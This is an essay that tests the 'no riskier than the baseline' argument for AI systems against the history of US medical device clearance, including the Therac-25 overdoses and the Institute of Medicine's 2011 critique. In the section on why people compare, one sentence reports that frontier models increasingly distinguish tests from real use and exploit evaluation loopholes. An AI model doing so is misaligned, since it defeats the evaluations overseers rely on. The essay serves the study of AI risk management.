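# Judging AI risk by comparison with what came before: lessons from medical device clearance

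## The argument from comparison and the device law built on it

Judging a new product by comparison means accepting it because it is no more dangerous than something already in use. Since 1976, most medical devices reviewed by the US government have reached the market this way. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now reason about their models in much the same way.

The other way to judge a product is to ask how dangerous it is in itself. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday case in which the two questions have different answers. An organization has to score applications, such as those for grants. Two people independently mark each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the organization combines each reader's marks into a weighted total. If the totals differ by more than some threshold, perhaps a full point, a third person resolves the difference.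 The organization now wants to replace one of the two readers with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that uses the same criteria.

Is the model safe? Nobody can really answer, because nobody knows which applications deserved the money. The organization never checked its old scores against a right answer, and there may not be one. Is the model riskier than the person it replaces? That looks far more tractable. The organization can give both the same applications and see where they disagree, or reword an application without changing its meaning and see whether the score moves. (Consistency is not the same as being right, of course. A reader who always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent.)

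Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, without reference to anything else. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new system and the risk under a baseline, and the baseline is whatever situation, product or level of performance someone has chosen for the comparison. In the grant example it is the pair of human readers. Chen and colleagues write the relation as a subtraction:

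marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

A positive result means the new system adds risk, and a negative one means it reduces risk. Risk here is a list of quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost, so a system can improve on one and get worse on another. Under the *MARIA* rule, one system beats another only if it is no worse on any dimension the evaluators have selected and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the two are incomparable, and evaluators can't call the new system "safer than before".

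Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an amount of harm, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Why people compare

Comparison is most appealing for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes them as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, which makes it hard to list everything that might go wrong. Their absolute risk is also hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Testing before release has become harder too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*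 (2026) notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

People like comparison mainly because it avoids that estimate. An evaluator who doesn't know how likely an AI-assisted attack is can still ask whether a model gives an attacker anything that a search engine does not. Williams and colleagues think the method is sensible in general, though they go on to criticize one use of it.

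The argument from comparison has precedents outside AI, in nuclear energy and in European transport regulation. The transport principle, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The shift toward comparison in AI is still a departure from ordinary risk management, which traditionally works from the severity and likelihood of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organizations in frontier AI increasingly rely on marginal risk instead, and that developers do not agree on the baseline.

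The comparison can even determine which dangers a company examines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk over existing tools as one of the features that make a risk suitable for a developer's safety framework. In the debate on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, some similarly argue that a model adds very little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts this reasoning but adds that most current evaluations don't systematically measure models against those baselines, so people often rely on the comparison without having made it.

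### Five premises

The argument from comparison, put briefly, runs as follows. People accept the old system; the new system is no riskier; so people should accept the new system. That sounds close to common sense, and sometimes it is sound. But it rests on five premises:

1. The new system resembles its predecessor in what determines risk.
2. Someone examined the predecessor's own risk and found it acceptable.
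3. Small permitted differences do not add up over repeated comparisons.
4. The baseline is what people would really have otherwise, at a similar scale of use.
5. A predecessor exists.

The following sections test each of these in turn against the record of medical devices and AI practice. The example of the grant readers is enough to show why the argument depends on each of them.

A new system can do the same job as the old one but fail differently. Two human readers make their mistakes largely independently, which is why it helps to call in a third when they disagree. Suppose the organization goes further and replaces both readers with copies of one model. The copies would tend to make the same mistakes on the same applications, so they would seldom disagree and the third reader would seldom see a file. Average scores could stay almost the same even though this safeguard had stopped working.

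The subtraction shows why someone needs to have examined the predecessor. If a new system adds nothing to the old one's risk, it is at most as risky as the old one, which is reassuring only to someone who knows how risky the old one was. Chen and colleagues write that the risks of existing systems are "rarely quantified or formally assessed", and that people usually accept the results because nothing has gone badly wrong or because there is no better alternative. They therefore assume that the human arrangement is tolerable, and they expect that people inside the organization may resist any evaluation that calls it into question. The assumption may be fair enough for deciding whether to switch from one process to another, but it doesn't establish that the original process was acceptable.

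If each new version of a product can be up to 2% riskier than the one before, a gap too small for most tests to detect, the risk can double after 35 versions even though every comparison seemed acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a similar danger with AI models, where each release may look safe next to the models already available while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable.

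Then there is the question of what people would have had otherwise. A comparison with two careful readers means little if the organization was about to cut back to one tired one, and in that case the comparison is unfair to the model. Scale can tip things the other way. Say two readers get 5% of 1,000 applications wrong, which makes 50 mistakes a year. A model with exactly the same error rate, cheap enough that the organization now takes in 20,000 applications, makes 1,000. (It also serves many more applicants, which may well be worth it, but that is an argument about benefits and no longer one about equal risk.)

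Finally, the method needs a baseline risk to subtract. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* separates risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as an AI system going rogue, and usually prefers marginal risk for the first kind. When AI creates the risk, the baseline is zero, so marginal risk equals absolute risk and evaluators have to make the estimate that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

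### How US law sorts medical devices

Device law is a good place to test these premises because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the argument to thousands of products a year, and because device failures are recorded in reports and recalls. The devices the agency regulates range from tongue depressors to heart–lung machines, and the *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from its device center, puts their number at 264,670.

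Before 1976 a company could generally sell a device without prior FDA review. Congress ended that with the Medical Device Amendments, but it did not simply copy the rules for drugs. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, a health advisory body, is the best-known study of the resulting system. It explains that manufacturers change devices often and in small steps, whereas any change to a drug's molecule in effect makes a new drug. Many devices also serve so few patients that a large trial before sale is not feasible. Direct evidence about a device was therefore hard to get, which gave comparison some of the same appeal it has in AI.

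The amendments created three classes of device according to risk. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, gives an example of each:

- Class I, low risk: an elastic bandage. General controls, such as registering the manufacturer and listing the device, are enough.
- Class II, moderate risk: a stethoscope. Special controls, such as particular labeling or studies after sale, come on top of the general ones.
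- Class III, high risk: a silicone gel-filled breast implant. The general controls apply, and the device also needs premarket approval.

Under premarket approval (PMA), the strict route, the manufacturer has to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, meaning that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. PMA is the closest thing in device law to a judgment of absolute risk, although it also takes benefits into account.

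The comparative route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it begins to sell a device and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Roughly, this means that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective. The FDA's finding compares the two devices and does not establish how safe the predicate was.

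The first predicates were preamendment devices, which the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* defines as those in commercial distribution before May 28, 1976, the day the amendments became law. Any later device without an equivalent falls automatically into Class III, however harmless it is. Since 1997, the FDA has been able to use De Novo classification to move such a device into Class I or II if its risk is low or moderate. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

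Congress meant the 510(k) route as a "short-term expedient", in the Institute of Medicine's words, to let new devices onto the market while the FDA classified the devices already on sale. It instead became the main route for devices that need premarket review. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine found that 67% of devices entering the market were exempt from any such review, about a third came through 510(k) clearance and 1% through PMA. The exempt share is large partly because a 1997 law freed most types of Class I device and some types of Class II device from the notification requirement.

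Newer figures include only devices that need review. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* covers the submissions the agency received in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*, searched the FDA's records for the devices it authorized in calendar 2025.

| Route | Share of devices entering the market, 2011 (Institute of Medicine) | Submissions received, fiscal 2025 (FDA) | Authorizations, 2025 (Fitzgerald) |
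|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from premarket review | 67% | – | – |
| 510(k) clearance | about a third | 4,151 | 3,238 |
| De Novo classification | – | 69 | 27 |
| Premarket approval | 1% | 90 | 41 |

The 90 submissions for premarket approval include requests for major changes to devices that already had it, along with a few rarer kinds of application. Among these three routes, 510(k) made up about 96% of submissions and 98% of authorizations. More than a decade earlier, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defense of the method, similarly reported that 98% of the devices that needed review got 510(k) clearance.

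Fewer than 2 in 100 of the submissions in the table took the De Novo route, which is for devices that have no predicate. Perhaps new devices almost always resemble old ones, or perhaps the legal standard of resemblance is generous enough that a manufacturer can nearly always find a predicate. The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

When a device turns out to be defective or unsafe after it goes on sale, the manufacturer removes or corrects it in a recall. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes too, but numbers them in the opposite order from device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious, with a reasonable probability that the device will cause grave harm or death. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives examples of each class. Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart led to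 a Class I recall. Hip, knee and ankle implants in faulty packaging, which could make them wear out early, led to a Class II recall, and a breathing circuit with the wrong expiration date on its packet led to a Class III recall. A Class II device, judged moderate-risk before sale, can therefore end up in a Class I recall if it turns out to be capable of killing people.

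## How the FDA decides that a new device is equivalent to an old one

Comparing a new device with an old one is informative about safety only if the two are alike in whatever makes them dangerous. Congress defined the necessary likeness in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which put the FDA's existing practice into law. A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and also meets one of two conditions:

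- It has the same technological characteristics as the predicate.
- It has different ones, but the manufacturer's information shows that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A new device's technology counts as different only if its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly from the old device's. Only then must the new device be shown to be as safe and effective as the old one. When the use and technology both match, Congress assumed the new device would be equally safe.

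### The FDA's questions

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for reviewers and manufacturers, turns this definition into a series of questions.

| Question | What the manufacturer usually provides | What an unfavorable answer leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a legally marketed predicate? | The name of an earlier device | Class III, so PMA or De Novo classification |
| Is the intended use the same? | The proposed labeling | Class III, so PMA or De Novo classification |
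| Are the technological characteristics the same? | A comparison of materials, design, energy source and other features | The next question |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Information on what each difference could affect | Class III, so PMA or De Novo classification |
| Does the evidence show that the new device is as safe and effective? | A detailed description or test results, and occasionally clinical data | Refusal, but the manufacturer can try again with better data |

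The predicate may be a preamendment device that does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k), which is how chains of predicates form. The predicate can't be a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated.

A device's intended use is its general purpose. The FDA distinguishes this from the indications for use, which are the particular condition and patients named on the label. A manufacturer can change the indications without changing the intended use, as long as the change doesn't introduce a new safety problem or make an existing one much worse. For example, if the predicate is a surgical device for external injuries and a similar device is labeled for use inside a body cavity, infection becomes a concern that the earlier review didn't address,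 and the FDA may decide that the intended use is new. The FDA also pays extra attention when a device moves from adults to children or from hospital to home.

The FDA rarely refuses a device because it has a new intended use. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) studied the FDA's decisions on Class II and Class III submissions in fiscal 2005 to 2007. By its estimate, about 12% of the new devices had different indications from their predicates, but the FDA found a new intended use in fewer than 1% of all submissions.

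The hardest judgment is whether a technological difference raises a different question of safety or effectiveness. The FDA defines this as a question that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this test when compared with a mechanical tool for the same job, because the laser produces heat, and the question of how heat affects the embryo did not apply to the mechanical tool. A knee implant with a new coating passes when compared with one with an older coating, because reviewers need to know the same things about both coatings, including whether they are compatible with the body and whether they affect how the implant stays fixed.

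Whether a new device raises a different question from its predicate depends a good deal on how generally someone phrases the question. "Is the coating compatible with the body?" applies to every coating, while "Does this compound break down into something toxic after ten years?" may apply only to the new one. The more general the question, the easier it is to find that the predicate raised it too. The manufacturer still has to answer the question with evidence, so phrasing it broadly doesn't by itself let a bad coating through, but it does mean that reviewers may never look for a problem that only the new coating has.

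The FDA requires more evidence when the new device differs more from the old one. In GAO's study, the FDA cleared about half of all submissions on a description of the device alone. It cleared another 45% with the help of performance data and refused about 5%. Most performance data comes from tests of the device, not trials on patients. MPO's *GAO Weighs In on 510(k) Device Safety Debate* (2011), a trade press article, gives the FDA's figure that only 10% of cleared devices require clinical data.

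In the FDA's example of a performance test, the manufacturer of a new over-the-counter blood glucose meter checks the meter's readings against a laboratory instrument of known accuracy, then compares the result with the predicate's accuracy on the same kind of check. If the two meters perform equally well, they are equivalent. Meters of this type tend to have a fairly large error, so the new one can have one too.

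In 1997 Congress limited how much evidence the FDA can ask for. Under the "least burdensome" rule, when a device's technology differs from its predicate's, the FDA may request only the information necessary to decide whether the two are equivalent, and it must consider the least burdensome way of showing equivalence. The law now defines "necessary" as the minimum that would support a finding of equivalence. The rule explicitly does not change the standard for equivalence, so a device has to be just as safe as before. But it applies to devices with different technology, where the resemblance is weakest and a cautious reviewer would tend to want more data.

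### Using more than one predicate

A new device often resembles several old ones in different ways. The FDA prefers a single predicate but accepts more in some cases. A new dialysis catheter might have the external section of one earlier catheter and the tip of another, which is acceptable because all three have the same intended use. A bedside monitor can combine several instruments if each has a predicate and none interferes with the others, which matters because familiar parts can behave differently when combined.

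The FDA does not accept a "split predicate", in which the manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use. A company that wanted to sell the embryo laser might cite the mechanical tool to show that people already dissect embryos, and a tattoo-removal laser to show that people already use lasers on living tissue. There would still be no experience of what a laser does to an embryo. The FDA therefore generally has to be able to use a single predicate to answer every question up to and including whether the new device raises different questions of safety.

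After that, the manufacturer can cite another product, called a reference device, to justify its test methods. The maker of the coated knee implant, for instance, could cite a hip implant with the same coating and measure the coating's strength and wear in the same way. The hip implant wouldn't count as evidence that the knee implant is equivalent to an older device.

### An invented example

A company makes an electric blanket that keeps patients warm during surgery. It names as its predicate a blanket the FDA cleared some years ago, which does the same job by circulating warm water. Both labels describe keeping adults warm during operations, so the intended use is the same. If the company had added premature babies, whose skin burns more easily, the FDA might well have called the use new and ended the comparison there. The technology is different because the new blanket uses heating wires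 instead of water.

The FDA must decide whether the wires raise a different question of safety. The company will argue that the question for both blankets is whether they can burn the patient. A skeptical reviewer might ask what happens if a wire frays and one spot gets much hotter than the rest, which is hardly a concern with water. Either view is defensible. Suppose the FDA accepts the company's view. The company then runs both blankets for eight hours with temperature sensors all over them, finds that neither goes above 41°C, and gets its clearance.

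Suppose the water blanket has a mechanical valve that shuts off the water supply at 42°C regardless of the controls, while the electric blanket relies on software to limit its temperature. Nothing triggers the valve in eight hours of normal running, so the two blankets look equally safe. They would differ only if the controls failed. A reviewer could ask for a test with broken controls, but only if somebody had noticed that the valve helped make the old blanket safe.

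### How often new technology leads to refusal

By GAO's estimates, the FDA cleared about 88% of the Class II and Class III submissions with new technological characteristics that it decided in fiscal 2005 to 2007. GAO estimated that 154 out of every 1,000 submissions had new technology. The FDA cleared 136 of these, refused 13 for insufficient evidence and refused 5 because they raised new types of questions. The Institute of Medicine, citing GAO, reported a clearance rate of 99.5% for submissions with new technology. That figure probably comes from the last 5 refusals, since 99.5% of *all* submissions, with or without new technology, avoided refusal for raising new types of questions.

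According to GAO's figures, the FDA refused about 12% of devices with new technology and only 2% of those with the same technology as their predicates. New technology therefore makes refusal more likely, but only about 3% of devices with new technology failed at the step where reviewers ask whether the comparison with the predicate still makes sense.

Reviewers were much stricter with the riskiest devices, those in Class III. Some types of Class III device that were on sale before 1976 could still use the 510(k) route because the FDA had not yet required PMA for them. The FDA refused 22 of the 163 Class III submissions in the study for raising new types of questions, compared with fewer than 20 of about 4,900 Class II submissions.

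The low refusal rate has an innocent explanation. Manufacturers know the rules, can ask the FDA for advice before submitting, and have little reason to pay for a submission that is bound to fail. Some also withdraw when the FDA's requests for information suggest that a refusal is likely. GAO's study of technology left out these withdrawals because it covered only submissions on which the FDA reached a decision about equivalence. Among all Class I and Class II submissions in fiscal 2003 to 2007, 3% ended in refusal and another 6% ended in neither clearance nor refusal. That 6% includes withdrawals and cases where the manufacturer didn't reply in time, but also harmless outcomes such as duplicate submissions, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to about 9%.

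The Institute of Medicine concluded that showing equivalence to predicates is not a rigorous scientific way of adapting to new and increasingly complex technology, and that the lighter burden of 510(k) compared with PMA encourages manufacturers to prefer it. GAO put the standard fee in fiscal 2009 at $3,693 for a 510(k) submission and $200,725 for an original PMA submission. The FDA's average cost of review in fiscal 2005 was about $18,200 for a 510(k) and $870,000 for a PMA. Both the manufacturer and the agency therefore save a lot of money if they can agree that a device raises no new questions.

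These explanations are compatible, and refusal rates can't show how much each contributes. It would be more informative to know whether devices with new technology later failed in ways their predecessors did not, as at least one machine did, with terrible results.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

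The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger. The beam struck a target to produce the X-rays, which then passed through a filter that evened them out and greatly weakened them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could get an enormous dose.

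AECL had made two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were versions of older machines that had worked without a computer. The computer only made them more convenient to use, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL reused software from both models but left out many of the interlocks and relied on the software instead.

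In March 1986 a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error the software could miss a correction made during that time. This left some settings on X-ray and others on electron. The machine showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the dose had been too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, where his doctors had prescribed 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident the same thing happened to another patient there, who also died.

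The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. After the Texas accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, worked out that students were triggering the error by editing the treatment settings in unusual ways. The machine's independent protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error had seemed only a nuisance.

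Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-25 reached the US market through the 510(k) route, but their account of this step does not identify the predicate. The Therac-20 is an obvious candidate because the Therac-25 was developed from it, but that does not establish that it was the legal predicate. The Therac-25 went on sale before Congress wrote the 1990 definition of substantial equivalence and before the FDA extended its guidelines to software, so the case is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat such a machine now.

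The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine is still a good test of whether a device's safety can be inferred from its predecessor's record. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out remaining software errors because, it said, extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not justify the number. After the accidents, a medical physicist wrote that the excellent record of earlier machines had perhaps made people in the field complacent.

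A good safety record can mislead, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a software error sets up a dangerous beam once in 1,000 treatments, and the interlock fails to stop it once in every 1,000 of those. The machine then injures one patient in a million, and a hospital could use it for decades without an accident. Remove the interlock, and the same software injures one patient in 1,000. The good record depended on the software and the interlock together. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, and that reusing well-tried software does not guarantee safety in a new system. A count of blown fuses might have revealed the problem with the Therac-20, which a count of injuries would never have shown.

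The missing interlocks were one of several causes. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on any single factor, and they also criticize AECL's software practices and its failure to follow up early reports of injuries. In January 1987 a different software error led to another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The FDA concluded that it could not rely on software alone, however many errors AECL corrected, and called for a hardware interlock to make sure the turntable was in position before the beam came on. In effect, AECL had to restore some of the hardware protection its earlier machines had.

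In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. In a side-by-side comparison of features, a software-controlled backup could look the same as the old kind, even though the software failure that made the backup necessary might also disable it.

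## Predecessors that were never tested: the Institute of Medicine's verdict

A new device that matches its predicate in everything that affects safety is about as dangerous as the predicate, but someone still has to know how dangerous the predicate was. In July 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the FDA had never checked this for most predicates.

The FDA had asked for the study in September 2009. In the years around that request, members of Congress and a health insurers' association wrote to the agency with doubts about the 510(k) process, and newspapers reported problems with a cleared artificial hip, a knee patch, surgical mesh and tubing connectors. Device companies complained that the process was slow and burdensome. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the process optimally protected patients and promoted innovation in support of public health and, if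 not, what Congress or the agency should change.

The committee met six times between March 2010 and January 2011, held two public workshops, commissioned four papers and searched the medical and legal literature. It did not audit the FDA's reviews. Because submissions contain trade secrets, the members saw only a few, partly redacted, and otherwise relied on studies by GAO and the FDA itself. Their main conclusion therefore rests on the law and its history, not on a count of injured patients. That makes it fairly easy to check, but it also means the conclusion is about what clearance establishes, not how safe cleared devices are.

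### Why clearance is not a finding of safety

How much a clearance shows about a device's safety depends on what was already established about its predicate. The Institute of Medicine listed four main kinds of predicate for Class II devices.

| Kind of predicate | Did the FDA assess its safety directly? |
|---|---|
| Preamendment device | No, it only assigned the type of device to a class |
| Device with premarket approval, later moved to Class II | Yes |
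| Device that came through De Novo classification | Yes |
| Device cleared through 510(k) | Generally no, it compared the device with another predicate |

Most predicates are either preamendment devices or devices cleared through 510(k). A chain of clearances therefore usually leads back to a device that was simply on sale in 1976.

The FDA reviewed those old devices only by type. Its advisory panels would consider infusion pumps in general, for example, ask what could go wrong with them, and recommend a class, without examining any particular company's pump. A type of device can deserve its moderate-risk label even if one manufacturer's model is badly designed. Congress planned a later review of each Class III device but no such review for Classes I and II, where it expected the FDA to deal with bad devices case by case after they went on sale. Even the sorting by type took until 1988, according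 to the Institute of Medicine.

Good enough controls might have made it unnecessary to test the old devices. The panels chose each class so that its controls would give reasonable assurance of safety, and a new device found equivalent to an old one comes under the same controls. Congress originally meant Class II devices to meet performance standards, which could have set requirements for their construction, materials and testing, whatever their predecessors were like. But the FDA never wrote standards or special controls for the vast majority of Class II types, and in 1990 Congress made them optional. Most of these devices therefore reached the market on the basis of equivalence. Even when a device has new technology, its test results only have to show that it is as safe as its predicate.

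### What the committee concluded

Conclusion 7-1 of the Institute of Medicine report is that 510(k) clearance is "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices with some exceptions". It adds that the process can't become such an evaluation as long as the standard is substantial equivalence to any previously cleared device. The FDA had described safe and effective devices as a goal of the process. The committee's chair, David Challoner, said that this goal and the promotion of innovation were "fundamentally at odds with the statutes" the agency had to follow, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011).

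In Conclusion 7-2, the committee found that the information needed to tell how far the clearance process helps or hinders innovation did not exist. Industry studies had mostly measured how quickly devices reached the market. The committee did not accept speed as a measure of innovation, because it counted a change as innovation only if it improved the quality of health care, its efficiency, or access to it.

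Under Recommendation 7-1, the FDA would first gather enough information to design a new system for Class II devices, one that combines review before sale with monitoring afterwards and gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life. Congress would then replace the 510(k) process with that system by law. The committee wanted this "as soon as reasonably possible" but set no date. It declined to suggest repairs to the existing process, considering them a poor use of the FDA's money, but suggested a trial of a modified De Novo process as a possible replacement. Comparison with other devices could still be part of the evidence under a new system but would no longer be the whole standard.

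The committee also worried about bad predicates. A clearance binds the FDA in later decisions unless the agency rescinds it or takes the device off the market, so a manufacturer can legally cite an unsafe device as a predicate. The FDA's computer systems could not trace the history of its clearances, which made such devices hard to find.

The committee saw no public-health crisis, and it explicitly declined to suggest that "all, many, or even any" cleared devices were unsafe or ineffective. It also granted that the continued use of preamendment devices gives "at least a level of confidence" in them.

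How much confidence a long record of use justifies depends on whether people would notice and report the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors have used a device 30,000 times and nobody has reported an injury. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the rate of *reported* injuries is probably below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If people recognize and report every injury, that is also the limit on the true rate. If they report only one injury in 20, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500. People will report a pump that catches fire, but probably not an implant that slightly raises the rate of an infection many patients get anyway. The committee found the FDA's monitoring too weak to support confident conclusions about devices in use, so its own concession about long use can't provide much assurance about less visible harms.

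### A pacemaker in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court had accepted a similar view of clearance 15 years earlier. Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that model in November 1982, less than two months after Medtronic notified the agency. Lohr and her husband sued in Florida, claiming among other things that Medtronic had designed the lead negligently.

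Medtronic answered that federal law blocked the claim. The 1976 amendments bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding of equivalence amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design, which a Florida jury could not override.

Writing for the majority in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, Justice Stevens (1996) rejected this argument. The FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. It had merely let Medtronic sell it because it was equivalent to leads sold before 1976. Stevens quoted the lower court's remark that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and cited figures from a 1987 hearing showing that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a PMA review. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned that clearance did not mean official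 approval, and that giving the impression that it did would be misbranding.

The Lohrs could therefore pursue their design claim. In 2008 the Court reached the opposite result for devices that had gone through premarket approval, the stricter route. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* bars state common-law claims that challenge the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in the form the FDA approved. Premarket approval therefore gives a manufacturer substantial protection from lawsuits, while one that uses clearance, the easier route, may have to defend its design in court. Lawsuits provide some of the scrutiny that clearance leaves out, but only after someone has been hurt.

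Some lawyers think the *Lohr* account is out of date. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the Court was describing a temporary process from the early years of device law, not the review manufacturers go through today. This argument has some merit. The FDA cleared Lohr's lead eight years before Congress wrote the present definition of equivalence, the 20-hour figure is old, and GAO later found that reviewers looked at performance data for about half of all submissions. But the more careful review still relies on comparison, and the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion as the Court about the process as it stood in 2011.

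### Why the process survived

The device industry attacked the report before it was published, according to a news post in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM, 2011). On the day of publication, the FDA (2011) announced that the process "should not be eliminated". Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device center, said that US devices had a strong track record and that many of the committee's findings matched changes already underway.

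AdvaMed, the main trade association, said that the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration. In *Epic Fail*, a trade press column, Thompson (2011) reported criticism that the committee had no members from industry, and complained that it had ignored seven proposals on which the FDA wanted advice. The second complaint is a little unfair, since the FDA's request came near the end of the committee's work, according to National Law Review (2011). AdvaMed had a better point when it objected to replacing the process with an "untried, unproven, and unspecified new legal structure", because the committee had not said what the new system would be.

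These critics mostly attacked the remedy rather than the reasoning behind it. Shuren's argument from track record comes closest to answering that reasoning, but it relies on long use, and the committee had just found that the data on devices in use could not support confident conclusions either way.

The consumer group Consumers Union (2011) supported the report and read it as a clear call to replace the system. Committee member William Vodra replied to the critics that nobody had to shut the process down that night. California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* quotes him as saying that by 2046 the country would not accept "waiving safety because a device showed equivalence to another item".

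Congress did not take up the central recommendation. Challoner argued for it before a Senate committee in November 2011, but senators from both parties had already objected. The 2012 law that renewed the FDA's user fees kept substantial equivalence, but it let manufacturers request De Novo classification without first failing to get 510(k) clearance. *Regulating Medical Devices* (Jeske and Joyce, 2026) finds that the report led to no significant changes at the time. The FDA proposed new guidance years later, including advice in 2023 on choosing better predicates.

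In *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Tarver (2026), writing as head of the FDA's device center, calls 510(k) and PMA central to the agency's work and says that the basic structure of the 1976 law "has served the nation well". The current negotiations over user fees have modest aims. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reports that the next agreement will focus on consistent reviews and domestic priorities.

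The explanation is partly political. In its advisory *The Institute of Medicine Report on the FDA 510(k) Device Clearance Process* (2011), the law firm Arnold & Porter correctly predicted that the process would last for years, because many in Congress were reluctant to support anything that opponents could describe as bad for innovation and jobs.

Another part is the workload. If the FDA gave each of the 4,151 submissions it received in fiscal 2025 a 1,200-hour review instead of a 20-hour one, it would need about 4.9 million more hours a year, or about 2,700 more full-time reviewers. The figures for review time are decades old and the committee never proposed PMA for everything, so this is only a rough upper estimate. But any replacement that examined devices directly would probably take a good deal more work than comparison does.

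The missing evidence probably also helped the process survive. A regulator that doesn't measure the risk of its predicates may never find out that it needed to. Because nobody had collected the data, the committee could not show that cleared devices were hurting large numbers of people, and without a visible crisis Congress had little reason to act.

### Measured, tolerated or merely legal

People who call an old product "accepted" can mean different things. They may mean that someone has measured its risk, by counting failures against uses or by testing it directly. They may mean that people have used it for a long time without anyone stopping them, or only that it is legal to sell.

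Device law requires only that the predicate be legal. A device first sold in the spring of 1976 became a preamendment device, just like one that hospitals had used for 30 years. Since 1990 a manufacturer has also been able to cite a recently cleared device without tracing its ancestry back to 1976. Such a predicate may have no measured risk and little history. The committee's "level of confidence" applied to old devices still in use, and it carries over to a newer device only to the extent that the newer device resembles them.

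People compare AI with established human decision processes, such as two people scoring grant applications. Such a process is plainly legal and has often been running for decades, but usually nobody has measured its error rate. Long use is weak evidence that it works well, because the organization sees only some of its mistakes. The organization may find out within a year or two that it funded a bad project, but when it rejects a good one, the applicant goes away and nobody learns what the project would have achieved. The process could have been turning down excellent applications since it began without its record showing it.

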